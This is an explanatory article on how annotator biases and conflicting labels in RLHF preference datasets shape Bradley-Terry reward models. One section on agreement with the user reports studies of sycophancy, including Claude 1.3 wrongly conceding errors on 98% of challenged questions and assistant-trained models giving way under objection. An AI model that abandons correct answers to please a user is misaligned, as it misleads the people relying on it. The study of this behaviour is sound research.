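# Human bias and label conflict in preference datasets, and what they do to a learned reward

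## Preference pairs, latent rewards and the decision boundary

A preference dataset records which of two responses to the same prompt people judged better. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these datasets in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model on thousands of these choices so that it can score any response, then train the language model to produce responses that score well. The people who label the pairs have biases and want different things, so labels in one dataset often contradict each other. What a reward model learns from contradictory labels depends on the statistical model that links choices to scores.

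### Why developers collect comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied the method to modern neural networks. They wanted to train agents on tasks whose reward functions are hard to write down, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip, taking three to five seconds per pair on average. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of numerical scores because comparisons were easier to give in some domains and equally useful for learning what people preferred. About an hour of feedback was enough to train the backflip.

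The same applies to text. Zhao (2026) writes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1, but may still confidently pick the more accurate or safer of two responses. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course that people can tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one themselves.

Developers can do without human judgement for some tasks, because a program can check a sum or run a piece of code and the result can serve as the reward. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a large open dataset built at NVIDIA, gives the example of writing an engaging story, where no program can verify creativity, pace or plot. Human comparisons therefore matter most where there is no correct answer, which is also where people have the most room to disagree.

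### What one record contains

A preference pair is a prompt with two candidate responses. An annotator compares the responses, and the preference label records which one the annotator chose. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes data in this form. Crowdworkers compared two model-written responses to a prompt and marked the more helpful or the more harmless one, with separate datasets for helpfulness and harmlessness. Anthropic had gathered this kind of data for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which describes updating models about once a week with fresh comparisons.

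Lambert uses a small teaching example about Paris. With a matching question as the prompt, the record looks like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | What is the capital of France? |
| Chosen response | Paris – the capital since 987, home of the Eiffel Tower. |
| Rejected response | Paris. |

A preference pair doesn't record who the annotator was, how strongly they felt or why they chose as they did. Annotators often provide more detail than the pair keeps. For example, Anthropic's early interface had an eight-point scale, with each end meaning that one of the two responses was much better. But Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces such grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

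Filtering and averaging also remove some disagreement before training. Wang and colleagues collected three to five independent judgements per pair, on a scale from −3 to 3 with no neutral option. They threw out any pair for which an annotator had called both responses invalid, kept the three judgements closest to each other, and discarded the pair if even those three differed by more than two points. They then averaged the three and rounded the result. Pairs that rounded to zero, some because annotators leaned slightly in opposite directions, stayed in the release of 40,476 pairs but not in the reward model's training data. The released data show very high agreement (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), but the researchers attribute part of it to the filtering, so the figure is a poor guide to how often people agree on a first reading.

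### From choices to scores

The standard link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which statisticians have long used to rank sports teams from the results of their matches. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) builds it up from an assumption that each item has a hidden positive strength p. The probability that a judge picks A over B is then A's share of the total strength:

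P(A chosen over B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

With strengths of 3 and 1, A wins 75% of the time. Strengths must be positive, which is awkward for a neural network that can output any number, so practitioners write each strength as the exponential of an unrestricted score, p = e^r. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(A) gives

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

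where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The score r is the latent reward. Nobody observes it; it is a quantity assumed to lie behind the labels. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward gap, and it alone determines the probability.

For a gap of 1, e^−1 is about 0.368, so the probability is 1/1.368, or 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88%, 3 gives 95%, and 5 gives 99.3%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings estimates the chance that one player beats the other.

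### Fitting a reward model is logistic regression

A reward model is a function with adjustable parameters that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. To fit it, developers look for the parameters under which the labels they actually collected are most probable. Each label has probability σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns a quantity to maximise into a loss to minimise:

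Loss = − Σ log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss on each label is its negative log-likelihood, −log σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's. The loss is 0.31 when the model scores the chosen response higher by 1, 1.31 when it scores it lower by 1, and about 5 when it scores it lower by 5. Each label pushes its own gap upward with a strength equal to the steepness of the loss, 1 − σ(gap). This is 0.27 when the chosen response is ahead by 1 and 0.99 when it is behind by 5, so the labels that most strongly contradict the current scores push hardest to change them.

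The connection with logistic regression, the textbook method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, is easiest to see when the score is linear. Let f(A) be a list of numbers describing response A (its length, say, or whether it contains a date), and let the score be a weighted sum, r(A) = w · f(A). If d = f(A) − f(B), the gap is w · d and the Bradley-Terry probability is σ(w · d), which is an ordinary logistic regression with d as its input. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) traces this version to Springall (1973). In current reward models, a neural network produces the description and the score need not be linear in it. The loss is the same, however, and Zhao still calls the procedure "logistic regression on reward differences".

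Unlike the textbook method, this one has no intercept, the constant that a regression normally adds to its weighted sum. Swapping A and B must turn a probability of 73% into 27%, but an intercept would prevent this by giving a fixed advantage to whichever response came first.

The regression form also explains how a reward model can work with so little data per response. Sun and colleagues contrast it with public chatbot leaderboards, one of which had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, or more than 26,000 per model, enough to estimate each model's score separately. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in a single comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons, whereas estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N. The reward model can only estimate the scores from so few comparisons by using features that responses share. A label on one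 pair therefore changes the scores of many other responses, and two labels can conflict even when no two annotators saw the same pair.

### The decision boundary

A reward model also works as a classifier, predicting that the annotator will choose the response in a pair with the higher score. The prediction switches where the gap between the scores is zero and the probability is 50%, and the pairs with that gap make up the decision boundary. This boundary divides pairs by which response is predicted to be chosen, rather than dividing good responses from bad ones. In the linear case, it is the set of differences d where w · d = 0, which is a flat surface through the origin. The further a pair lies from that surface, the more confident the prediction is.

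A reward model is a restricted kind of classifier. An unrestricted classifier could read both responses together and return any probability for any pair, but a reward model must give each response a single score, regardless of which response it is compared with. Its predictions are therefore always transitive: if A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. The probabilities are restricted too, because score differences add. If annotators choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, both differences are 1, so the difference between A and C must be 2 and the model must predict 88% for that pair. Ten responses to one prompt form 45 pairs, but the model has only nine independent score differences with which to fit all 45 probabilities.

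In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note that real preferences violate this assumption, for instance by being cyclic (A over B, B over C, C over A). Lambert makes the related complaint that one number has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste all at once. Still, the restriction is useful because it gives each response a score that a language model can be trained to increase, which a table of pairwise probabilities does not directly provide.

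### Only gaps have meaning

Adding 100 to the score of every response to one prompt does not change the gaps between those scores, the predicted probabilities or the loss. Zhao proves the general case, in which the added constant can differ between prompts. Comparisons within a prompt therefore cannot show whether a response is good in absolute terms, or whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another. Because the zero point is arbitrary, Christiano and colleagues normalized their rewards to have a mean of zero.

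A reward gap of 1 means that annotators choose the higher-reward response 73% of the time, but not necessarily that they think it is much better. Near-unanimous annotators produce a large gap even if each has only a slight preference, and careless annotators shrink the gap between an excellent response and a poor one.

Developers then train the language model itself, called the policy, by having it generate responses and adjusting it to make high-reward responses more probable. A penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps the policy's responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The arbitrary constant doesn't affect this step either, because it changes the reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, but it uses the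 same Bradley-Terry likelihood and so makes the same assumptions.

### Three reasons for an unexpected label

Suppose most annotators prefer the longer answer about Paris and the fitted gap favours it, but one annotator picks the bare "Paris." The recorded label looks the same whether the cause is random error, bias or a different preference. Random error is a slip that is equally likely to favour either response, such as a wrong click or a lapse in concentration. Bias is a systematic pull on judgement from something the comparison was not meant to measure, such as which answer appeared first on the screen. If the annotator wants short answers, the label is correct but reflects a different preference.

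As labels accumulate, random errors tend to cancel. A bias that most annotators share does not, and more labels only make it look better established. Differences in preference also persist, with the share of votes for each view approaching the share of annotators who hold it.

The Bradley-Terry model allows for one kind of random error. Sun and colleagues spell out the model's assumptions. Each response has a fixed true score, and an annotator perceives that score plus some personal deviation, then picks the response that looks better. The Bradley-Terry formula follows exactly if the difference between the two deviations is drawn afresh for each comparison from a standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on zero. (A normal distribution gives the closely related Thurstone model of 1927. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also derives Bradley-Terry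 as a special case of a broader probabilistic model.) Sun and colleagues call the deviation "bias", but it is random error in the sense used here because it favours neither response on average. It leads the annotator to pick the worse response in 27% of comparisons when the true scores differ by 1, and in 0.7% when they differ by 5.

People also make mistakes that don't depend on how close the comparison is. Christiano and colleagues found it helpful to assume a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, because human error does not fall to zero as the reward gap becomes extreme. Under that assumption, the chance of an unexpected label at a gap of 5 is 5.6%, instead of the 0.7% under the plain Bradley-Terry loss, which makes no allowance for random answers. The chance never falls below 5%, however large the gap. The penalty for an unexpected label at a gap of 5 drops from about 5 to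 2.9, so a single mistake distorts the scores less.

The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for bias either. If annotators lean towards longer responses, the labels reflect the true difference in reward plus a bonus for length, and the fitted reward includes that bonus. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, uses the formula without assuming any knowledge of the annotator's systematic bias, and concedes that this could lead to poor inference about what the annotator prefers.

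Differences in preference fall outside the model for another reason. The formula uses one score, r(A), for everybody and doesn't take the annotator's identity as an input. Each person's tastes can't be treated as part of the random deviation, even when annotators are drawn at random, because the derivation needs deviations that are unrelated from one comparison to the next, and a person's tastes carry over. Someone who dislikes padding will dislike it both in the answer about Paris and in the answer to the next prompt.

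## Biases in a single human comparison

An annotator comparing two long answers rarely has time to check every claim. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) argue in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that annotators look for shortcuts, judging more by surface properties such as fluency than by properties that are harder to verify, such as factual accuracy.

The Bradley-Terry model puts the resulting biases on a rough common scale, because a consistent bias has the same effect in the model as a difference in reward. A bias that leads annotators to choose one of two equally good responses 56% of the time is equivalent to a reward gap of 0.24, and one that leads them to choose it 60% of the time is equivalent to a gap of 0.41. Most measured biases are about this small, but they can still change which response annotators choose more often when the two are close in quality. If the better response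 leads by 0.2, annotators should choose it 55% of the time. A bias of 0.24 toward the other response reduces that to 49%.

### Length

Length is easy to see, and an annotator may take it as a sign of thoroughness, which moves the label towards the longer answer. To measure this, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, calculated how often the label would match a rule that always picks the longer response. In WebGPT, one of their datasets, which holds about 19,600 human-labelled examples of long answers to open-ended questions, the rule matched 55.7% of the labels, equivalent to a reward gap of 0.23. The reward model they trained on the same data did only 5.8 percentage points better, at 61.5%.

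Their other two datasets show why the 55.7% may not be pure bias. One used answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and the label recorded which answer had more upvotes. Picking the longer answer matched 59.6% of those labels. In the other, RLCD, a language model wrote both responses, one of them under instructions such as "generate unhelpful outputs", and the label came from the instructions rather than from a person's choice. The longer response still won 63.1% of the time. Longer responses can therefore win without any biased annotator, perhaps because a real attempt to help takes more words. Singhal and colleagues accept that length may reflect how informative an answer is. Isolating the bias would require pairs that differ in length but are otherwise equally good.

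Hosking and colleagues compared quality ratings with word counts and found that annotators preferred longer responses, but only until repetition became a problem.

### Confident tone

People tend to believe a claim more readily when the speaker sounds sure of it. Hosking and colleagues tested this by adding a hidden instruction before each prompt, telling the model to answer either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and with uncertainty. The prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and five models from 2023 or earlier wrote the responses. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and a separate group marked errors. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true rates.

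The table gives the share of responses marked as containing a factual error, leaving out those where the model refused to answer.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. They marked errors at 57% of the researchers' rate in cautious responses, 21% in responses with no instruction, and 9% in assertive ones. They were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but their pay suggests they typically spent less than three minutes checking two responses for seven kinds of error. They earned £0.60 per pair, and median earnings were above £13 an hour.

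The researchers' figures are less certain than they look. The 300 examples were split among five versions of the instruction (two of which varied the complexity of the language), or about 60 each, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three responses. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they concede that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. The cautious responses may contain fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. None of this explains why crowdworkers marked fewer errors as the tone became more assertive, since the researchers found no sign that the assertive responses were more accurate.

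The effect on a comparison has to be inferred, because error marks are not preference labels. Ratings of assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of overall quality, and the cautious responses got the worst quality ratings. The influence could run either way, since a good answer may come across as more assertive. In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score the most, while factual errors lowered it much less. An assertive tone may therefore keep annotators from noticing a false claim, and they may not penalise it heavily even when they do notice it.

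### Agreement with the user

When a prompt includes the user's opinion, an annotator may prefer the response that agrees with it, either because they see agreement as good service or because they find the answer convincing without checking it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval through such agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked whether human labels encourage it in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*.

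They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness data that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. For each pair, the language model GPT-4 judged which response was more truthful, more polite, more in line with the user's views and so on, for 23 features in all. Each feature φ was recorded as +1 if response A had more of it, −1 if B did, and 0 if they were level. Sharma and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression:

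P(A chosen over B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

This has the same form as the linear reward model in the previous section. Each weight α is the reward gap that one feature produces when the responses are equal on all the others. The regression initially assumed that every weight was close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative, so a feature gained a large weight only if the data supported it. It correctly predicted 71.3% of labels on held-out pairs, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

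A single feature changed the probability of being chosen by at most about 6 percentage points, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.24. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences stayed among the strongest features when the researchers left out a sixth of the data or hid another feature. An authoritative tone was stronger than agreement in some of these checks, so real preference labels support Hosking and colleagues' result. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, and it conflicts with agreement only when the user is wrong.

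Headings and bullet points can make an answer look careful before anyone has read it, which would move the label towards the tidier response. The same regression gives a rough upper limit on this effect. One of its 23 features was whether a response was organised clearly and logically, so the effect of that feature was also no more than about 6 points. But the feature covers much more than layout, and good organisation is often a fair reason to prefer an answer.

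A regression on existing labels can't rule out that agreement correlates with some quality the features miss. Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a more direct test with 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that eating carrots improves night vision. Crowdworkers saw a user state the misconception, followed by one response that explained the error and one that argued for the false belief. Five people judged each pair and could not look anything up. They tended to prefer the truthful response, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise as false.

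The test was demanding because the researchers generated 4,096 false responses to each misconception and used a reward model to pick the best one. The crowdworkers did not hold these misconceptions, so the responses did not flatter them. The test therefore measures how often a persuasive falsehood wins over someone who doesn't share the user's belief, and an annotator who does share it could well do worse.

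Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five assistants of that period, most extremely in Claude 1.3, which wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged it. Those models are long out of date, but newer models still show the behaviour. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 saved versions of open models at different stages of training. Models trained only to predict text largely kept to their stated answer when a user objected, while every model trained further as an assistant sometimes gave way. This fits the idea that human labels contribute to sycophancy but doesn't prove it, because the further training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences.

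It is also unclear why annotators choose sycophantic responses. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field and concludes that current research does not evaluate how people perceive supposedly sycophantic responses. An annotator who picks one may enjoy the flattery, or may just think the response is the better answer.

### Order and first impressions

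An annotator who favours whichever response comes first, or is on the left, biases the label for reasons unrelated to the text. The usual test is to show the same pair again with the positions reversed. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) describes a version in which human judges see 15 pairs and the same 15 with the responses swapped. Each annotator's bias score is the number of biased choices divided by 15. The researchers used a similar method for the bandwagon effect (following what other people supposedly prefer) and for distraction by irrelevant details, switching a biasing sentence from one response to the other.

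In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an earlier dataset in the same series as Wang and colleagues' dataset, preferences for the two response positions differed by 5.1%. If that means a split of about 52.5% to 47.5%, it corresponds to a reward gap of 0.10, less than half the gap for the preference for longer answers in WebGPT. The paper lists annotators' order bias as only one possible reason for the difference. It also cites a range of 25% to 75% for language models acting as judges, but that range comes from 2023 tests of GPT-4 and Claude and is weak evidence about current models.

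Anchoring is a related effect in which a first number or impression pulls later judgements towards it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the biases known to affect people's stated preferences, but does not measure it. Hosking and colleagues came closer to measuring it when they checked their annotators' attention by sometimes including a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. Annotators rated this response below the other one more than 97% of the time, and rightly called it irrelevant. But they also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, although factuality and self-contradiction don't depend on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators quickly form an opinion of the whole response, which then influences their other judgements. In a preference comparison,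 one obvious flaw could therefore count against a response more than it should.

### Fatigue and strain

The same person may also judge differently from one hour to the next. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares the scores each person gave to responses to similar prompts, and counts two scores as inconsistent if they are at least 15 points apart. The median annotator was inconsistent on more than half of these pairs in the PRISM dataset and on about a third in PluriHarms. Some of the differences may be justified, since similar prompts can still deserve different scores. But because these figures are medians, a few careless annotators can't account for them.

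Fatigue is one possible cause. A tired annotator can save effort by pressing the same button repeatedly. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) follows three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in several batches. Their average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 to 1.5 labels at first to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. The increase was clear for two of the three, and their runs of five or more became more common in the batches where agreement fell most steeply. With so few people and a different kind of label, the result is only suggestive for preference data. An annotator who did the same with preference pairs would favour one side of the screen, but this would not systematically favour either response if the sides were random.

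Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that sustained stress may systematically shift what annotators reward, for example toward more intense emotional validation. Their paper proposes a method for checking this, with five testable predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but reports no measured effect. They also acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, with less from people who rank responses.

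The reasoning is still useful because it shows when changes in an annotator's state would matter. Suppose a calm annotator chooses the more validating of two responses 27% of the time, and a strained annotator chooses it 73% of the time. If a third of the labels come from strained annotators, the overall rate is 42%, and collecting more labels under the same conditions would not bring it back to 27%. Changes of state behave like random error only if they are independent and balance out around the calm judgement.

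### The question, the training and the screen

Developers also influence labels through how they set up the task. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues did this without trying to change what people wanted. Their annotators compared short stretches of driving in a simple game, where each move subtracted 1 point, a coin added 1 and reaching the goal added 50.

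Two people can agree on those points and still compare the drives differently. One may add up the points each drive earned, called its partial return. The other may judge how far each drive fell short of the best possible play, called its regret. Suppose drive A takes three moves, collects two coins and ends three squares further from the goal than it started. Drive B starts from the same square and spends its three moves heading straight for the goal. A has earned −1 and B has earned −3, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 88% of people who add up points will choose A. But A needs six more moves than B to finish, which leaves it 4 points worse off in the end, so the model predicts that 2% of people who judge by regret will choose it.

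Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to steer people towards a particular method of comparison by displaying the relevant calculation on the screen, training them in the method beforehand, or changing only the wording of the question. The displayed calculation and the training both produced labels that closely followed the chosen method. But displaying the calculation is only possible in an experiment, because it requires knowing the reward that developers are trying to learn. When people in a follow-up had to apply their training to a new type of task, their labels for one method no longer followed it at all, possibly because the work was too tiring. Changing the question had a significant effect only for some methods in some settings.

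These results don't give an effect size for chatbots. Most training data for language models involves judging a single response, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the different methods of comparison largely coincide in that case. Hosking and colleagues do provide some evidence from text. They compared quality scores from people who had just filled in a checklist of errors with scores from people who never saw it. For almost every type of error, the scores from people who had used the checklist were more closely related to the error. Whether this is a bias depends on what the developer wanted to measure. A checklist may correct for annotators' usual neglect of factual errors, but it also gives extra weight to whatever its designer included.

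Annotators may also answer differently when they believe their answers will train an AI system. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues review earlier studies in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement because they wanted to teach the system certain norms. Their labels then reflect what they think a model should learn, which may differ from what they would choose for themselves.

### Beliefs about the agent's abilities

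A comparison can also depend on what the annotator expects the system to do next. Dandekar and colleagues give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road well away from it. The cliff road is better for an excellent driver and dangerous for a poor one. An annotator who overestimates the car's driving may prefer the cliff road, and a car trained on that label could choose that road and drive off the cliff.

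They make the same point with a small decision problem. A safe action earns nothing. A risky action leads to a second decision, where the right choice earns 10 and the wrong one loses 10. If the annotator believes that the agent will choose correctly with probability q, the risky action is worth

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10

The annotator should prefer it at q = 0.9, where it is worth 8, but not at q = 0.3, where it is worth −4. The label reverses even though the rewards are the same.

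Dandekar and colleagues then used simple priming to change people's beliefs about what an agent could do, which produced a statistically significant change in their preferences. Standard theory assumes either that annotators consider only what happened or that they imagine a perfect agent acting from then on, and the result is evidence against both assumptions.

The researchers argue that annotators should base their judgements on roughly how well the agent will perform after training. In their simulations, assuming a perfect agent often led to a worse policy. They also prove a limit on the loss in a simplified case where the labels are error-free and the annotator misjudges the value of a single action by δ. The policy's expected reward then falls by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9, the loss could reach ten times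 the misjudgement.

### Shared and varying biases

Length, confident tone and agreement with the user are the best candidates for biases that most annotators share, because they show up in averages over many people. But an average doesn't show how many people share a bias. The 55.7% figure for WebGPT would result if every annotator leaned slightly towards longer answers, or if 11% always picked the longer answer and the rest ignored length. Telling these apart requires a separate figure for each annotator, like the bias scores in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*. Developers can't calculate these figures from labels that don't record who made them.

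Annotators may also share an order bias, which favors a response because of its position on the screen. Software can assign positions at random, so that each response is equally likely to benefit. The bias then acts like random error, and a reward model that isn't given the positions can't learn it. Developers can't randomize length or tone this way, because they are part of the response itself.

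Other biases mostly vary. Beliefs about an agent's abilities differ from person to person, and fatigue differs from moment to moment. The wording of the question and the design of the screen are usually the same for everyone on one project, but vary when developers combine data from several projects. Working conditions can also make a varying bias shared. If all annotators work the same long shifts or read the same description of the agent, their judgements may shift in the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that ordinary agreement checks would not remove such a bias, since the annotators would still agree. Biases that still vary do show up as disagreement, because they can lead to opposite labels for the same pair.

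## How biased and differing judgements produce contradictory labels

If a user wants a one-word answer but every annotator favours the longer of two responses, the labels all agree and are all wrong. If only half the annotators favour the longer response, the same pair receives opposite labels. Conflicting labels are therefore evidence that judgements vary, but agreement is not evidence that they are correct.

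A shared bias can raise agreement between annotators. If the better of two responses has a reward 1 higher than the other, annotators choose it 73% of the time, and two annotators picked at random agree 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). If a shared bias adds 3 to the worse response's perceived reward, that response leads by 2, so 88% of annotators choose it and two picked at random agree 79% of the time. A bias of 3 is far larger than those measured in the previous section, but smaller biases have the same effect when the responses are close in quality.

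### Four forms of conflict

The simplest conflict is a pair of responses with opposite labels, as when one annotator picks "Paris." and another picks the longer answer. No reward model can score each response above the other, so it must get at least one label wrong. The same person can also give both labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports 44 cases in the PRISM dataset where an annotator scored an identical prompt and response at least 15 points apart on different occasions. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. These are scores rather than comparisons, but someone whose scores for a reply vary this much could easily prefer it to an alternative on one day and reject it on another.

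Labels can also conflict when no pair appears twice. For example, one annotator might see "What is the capital of France?" and pick the short answer, while another sees "Which city is the capital of France?" with almost the same two answers and picks the long one. A ranking could satisfy both labels because the texts differ, but a reward model scores responses by features they share, and almost no features distinguish these two cases. Sometimes the wording changes the judgement. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, one annotator gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version of much the same request. For prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the annotators' paired ratings were more than 30 points apart.

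With three responses, labels can form a preference cycle even if each annotator is perfectly consistent. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives the standard example:

| Annotator | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A over B over C |
| 2 | B over C over A |
| 3 | C over A over B |

Two of the three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so a majority vote on each pair produces a cycle. Single labels can also form a cycle, as they do if annotator 1 compares A with B, annotator 2 compares B with C, and annotator 3 compares C with A. If each pair instead goes to one of the three at random, a cycle appears a third of the time.

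A single annotator can produce a cycle too, by judging each pair on a different quality. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes artificial cycles built this way from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates each response on several dimensions, such as honesty and helpfulness. In each cycle, response A beat B on one dimension, B beat C on another and C beat A on a third. GPT-4 supplied the ratings, so the exercise shows how cycles can arise but not how often people produce them.

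Nobody seems to have a good estimate of that frequency. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes the lack of a curated dataset of cyclic human preferences, and ordinary preference data can't substitute for one because most responses appear in only one comparison. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) argues that most observed cycles are noise, since removing them improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning. Noise can produce cycles, as an annotator who guesses on all three pairs among three responses creates one a quarter of the time. But the improvements don't show that the removed cycles were noise, because those tasks benefit from a clear ranking, and removing cycles could help even if the cycles reflected real differences in taste.

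Developers can also create conflict by merging datasets that annotators labelled by different criteria. For example, a prompt might ask for help planning a bank robbery, and the two responses might be a detailed plan and a refusal. An annotator told to choose the more helpful response may pick the plan, while one told to choose the more harmless response will pick the refusal. Their labels would then conflict even though both followed their instructions.

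Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness and harmlessness data separately, and found that reward models trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. If the two criteria were unrelated, accuracy would have been about 50%, so a lower result means the two sets of labels often favoured opposite kinds of response. Training on a mixture worked better, presumably because the prompt often shows whether helping or refusing is appropriate. Crowdworkers on the harmlessness task also chose the *more* harmful response, so anyone merging the datasets has to reverse those labels first.

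Differences in criteria are often harder to see. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) combines 1.3 million comparisons of long answers from three sources. Two contain direct comparisons, one of them from public conversations with chatbots. The third uses scores from Reddit and Stack Exchange, and counts a comment as preferred if it was posted later than another but scored higher. A forum score and a direct comparison can favour different answers even if everyone involved is careful.

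Two groups of annotators may also use the same scale differently. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues used one company to annotate the general, science and coding tasks and another to annotate the multilingual tasks. The first company's judgements clustered around "better" and the second's around no overall difference. They suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced responses closer in quality.

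### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two annotators give the same label. Two people who guess will agree half the time, so 60% is only a little better than guessing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If both annotators choose each side of the screen half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and a raw agreement of 75% gives a kappa of 0.5. If both choose the right-hand response 90% of the time, chance agreement is 82%, so a raw agreement of 82% gives a kappa of 0.

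When a dataset records how strongly annotators prefer a response, researchers often measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa. It compares the average squared difference between two annotators' answers with the average expected by chance. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses it because a disagreement between 0 and 4 is much more serious than one between 0 and 1, and squaring the differences makes the larger disagreement count 16 times as much. Weighted kappas are therefore not directly comparable with kappas from simple A-or-B labels.

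*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, published by OpenAI in March 2022, reports that raw agreement between labellers was 72.6% among those who produced its training data and 77.3% among those who produced none of it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the 72.6% came from labellers screened partly for agreeing with the researchers. That figure therefore probably overstates how often unscreened people would agree.

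The figure of about 63% that Bai and colleagues reported in April 2022 measures agreement between Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers, rather than among crowdworkers. It rests on only about 320 examples, so the margin of error is about 5 points either way. The researchers suspected that these examples were unrepresentative, because their reward model was also less accurate on them than on the full test set. They had not selected crowdworkers for agreement, and largely let them decide what "helpful" meant. If each option was chosen equally often, the two rates correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.26.

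An average agreement rate doesn't show whether conflict is spread evenly across pairs or concentrated in some of them. Agreement would be 72.6% if, on every pair, 84% of annotators chose the same response, but also if annotators were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the other 55%.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) examined two datasets with several annotators per pair, using the individual judgements from before the usual filtering. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. The version of HelpSteer2 it used has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. The HelpSteer2 annotators scored each response separately, so the paper used the difference between the two scores as the preference. Agreement between annotators, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

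One study classed a pair of responses as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better, leaving out cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other.

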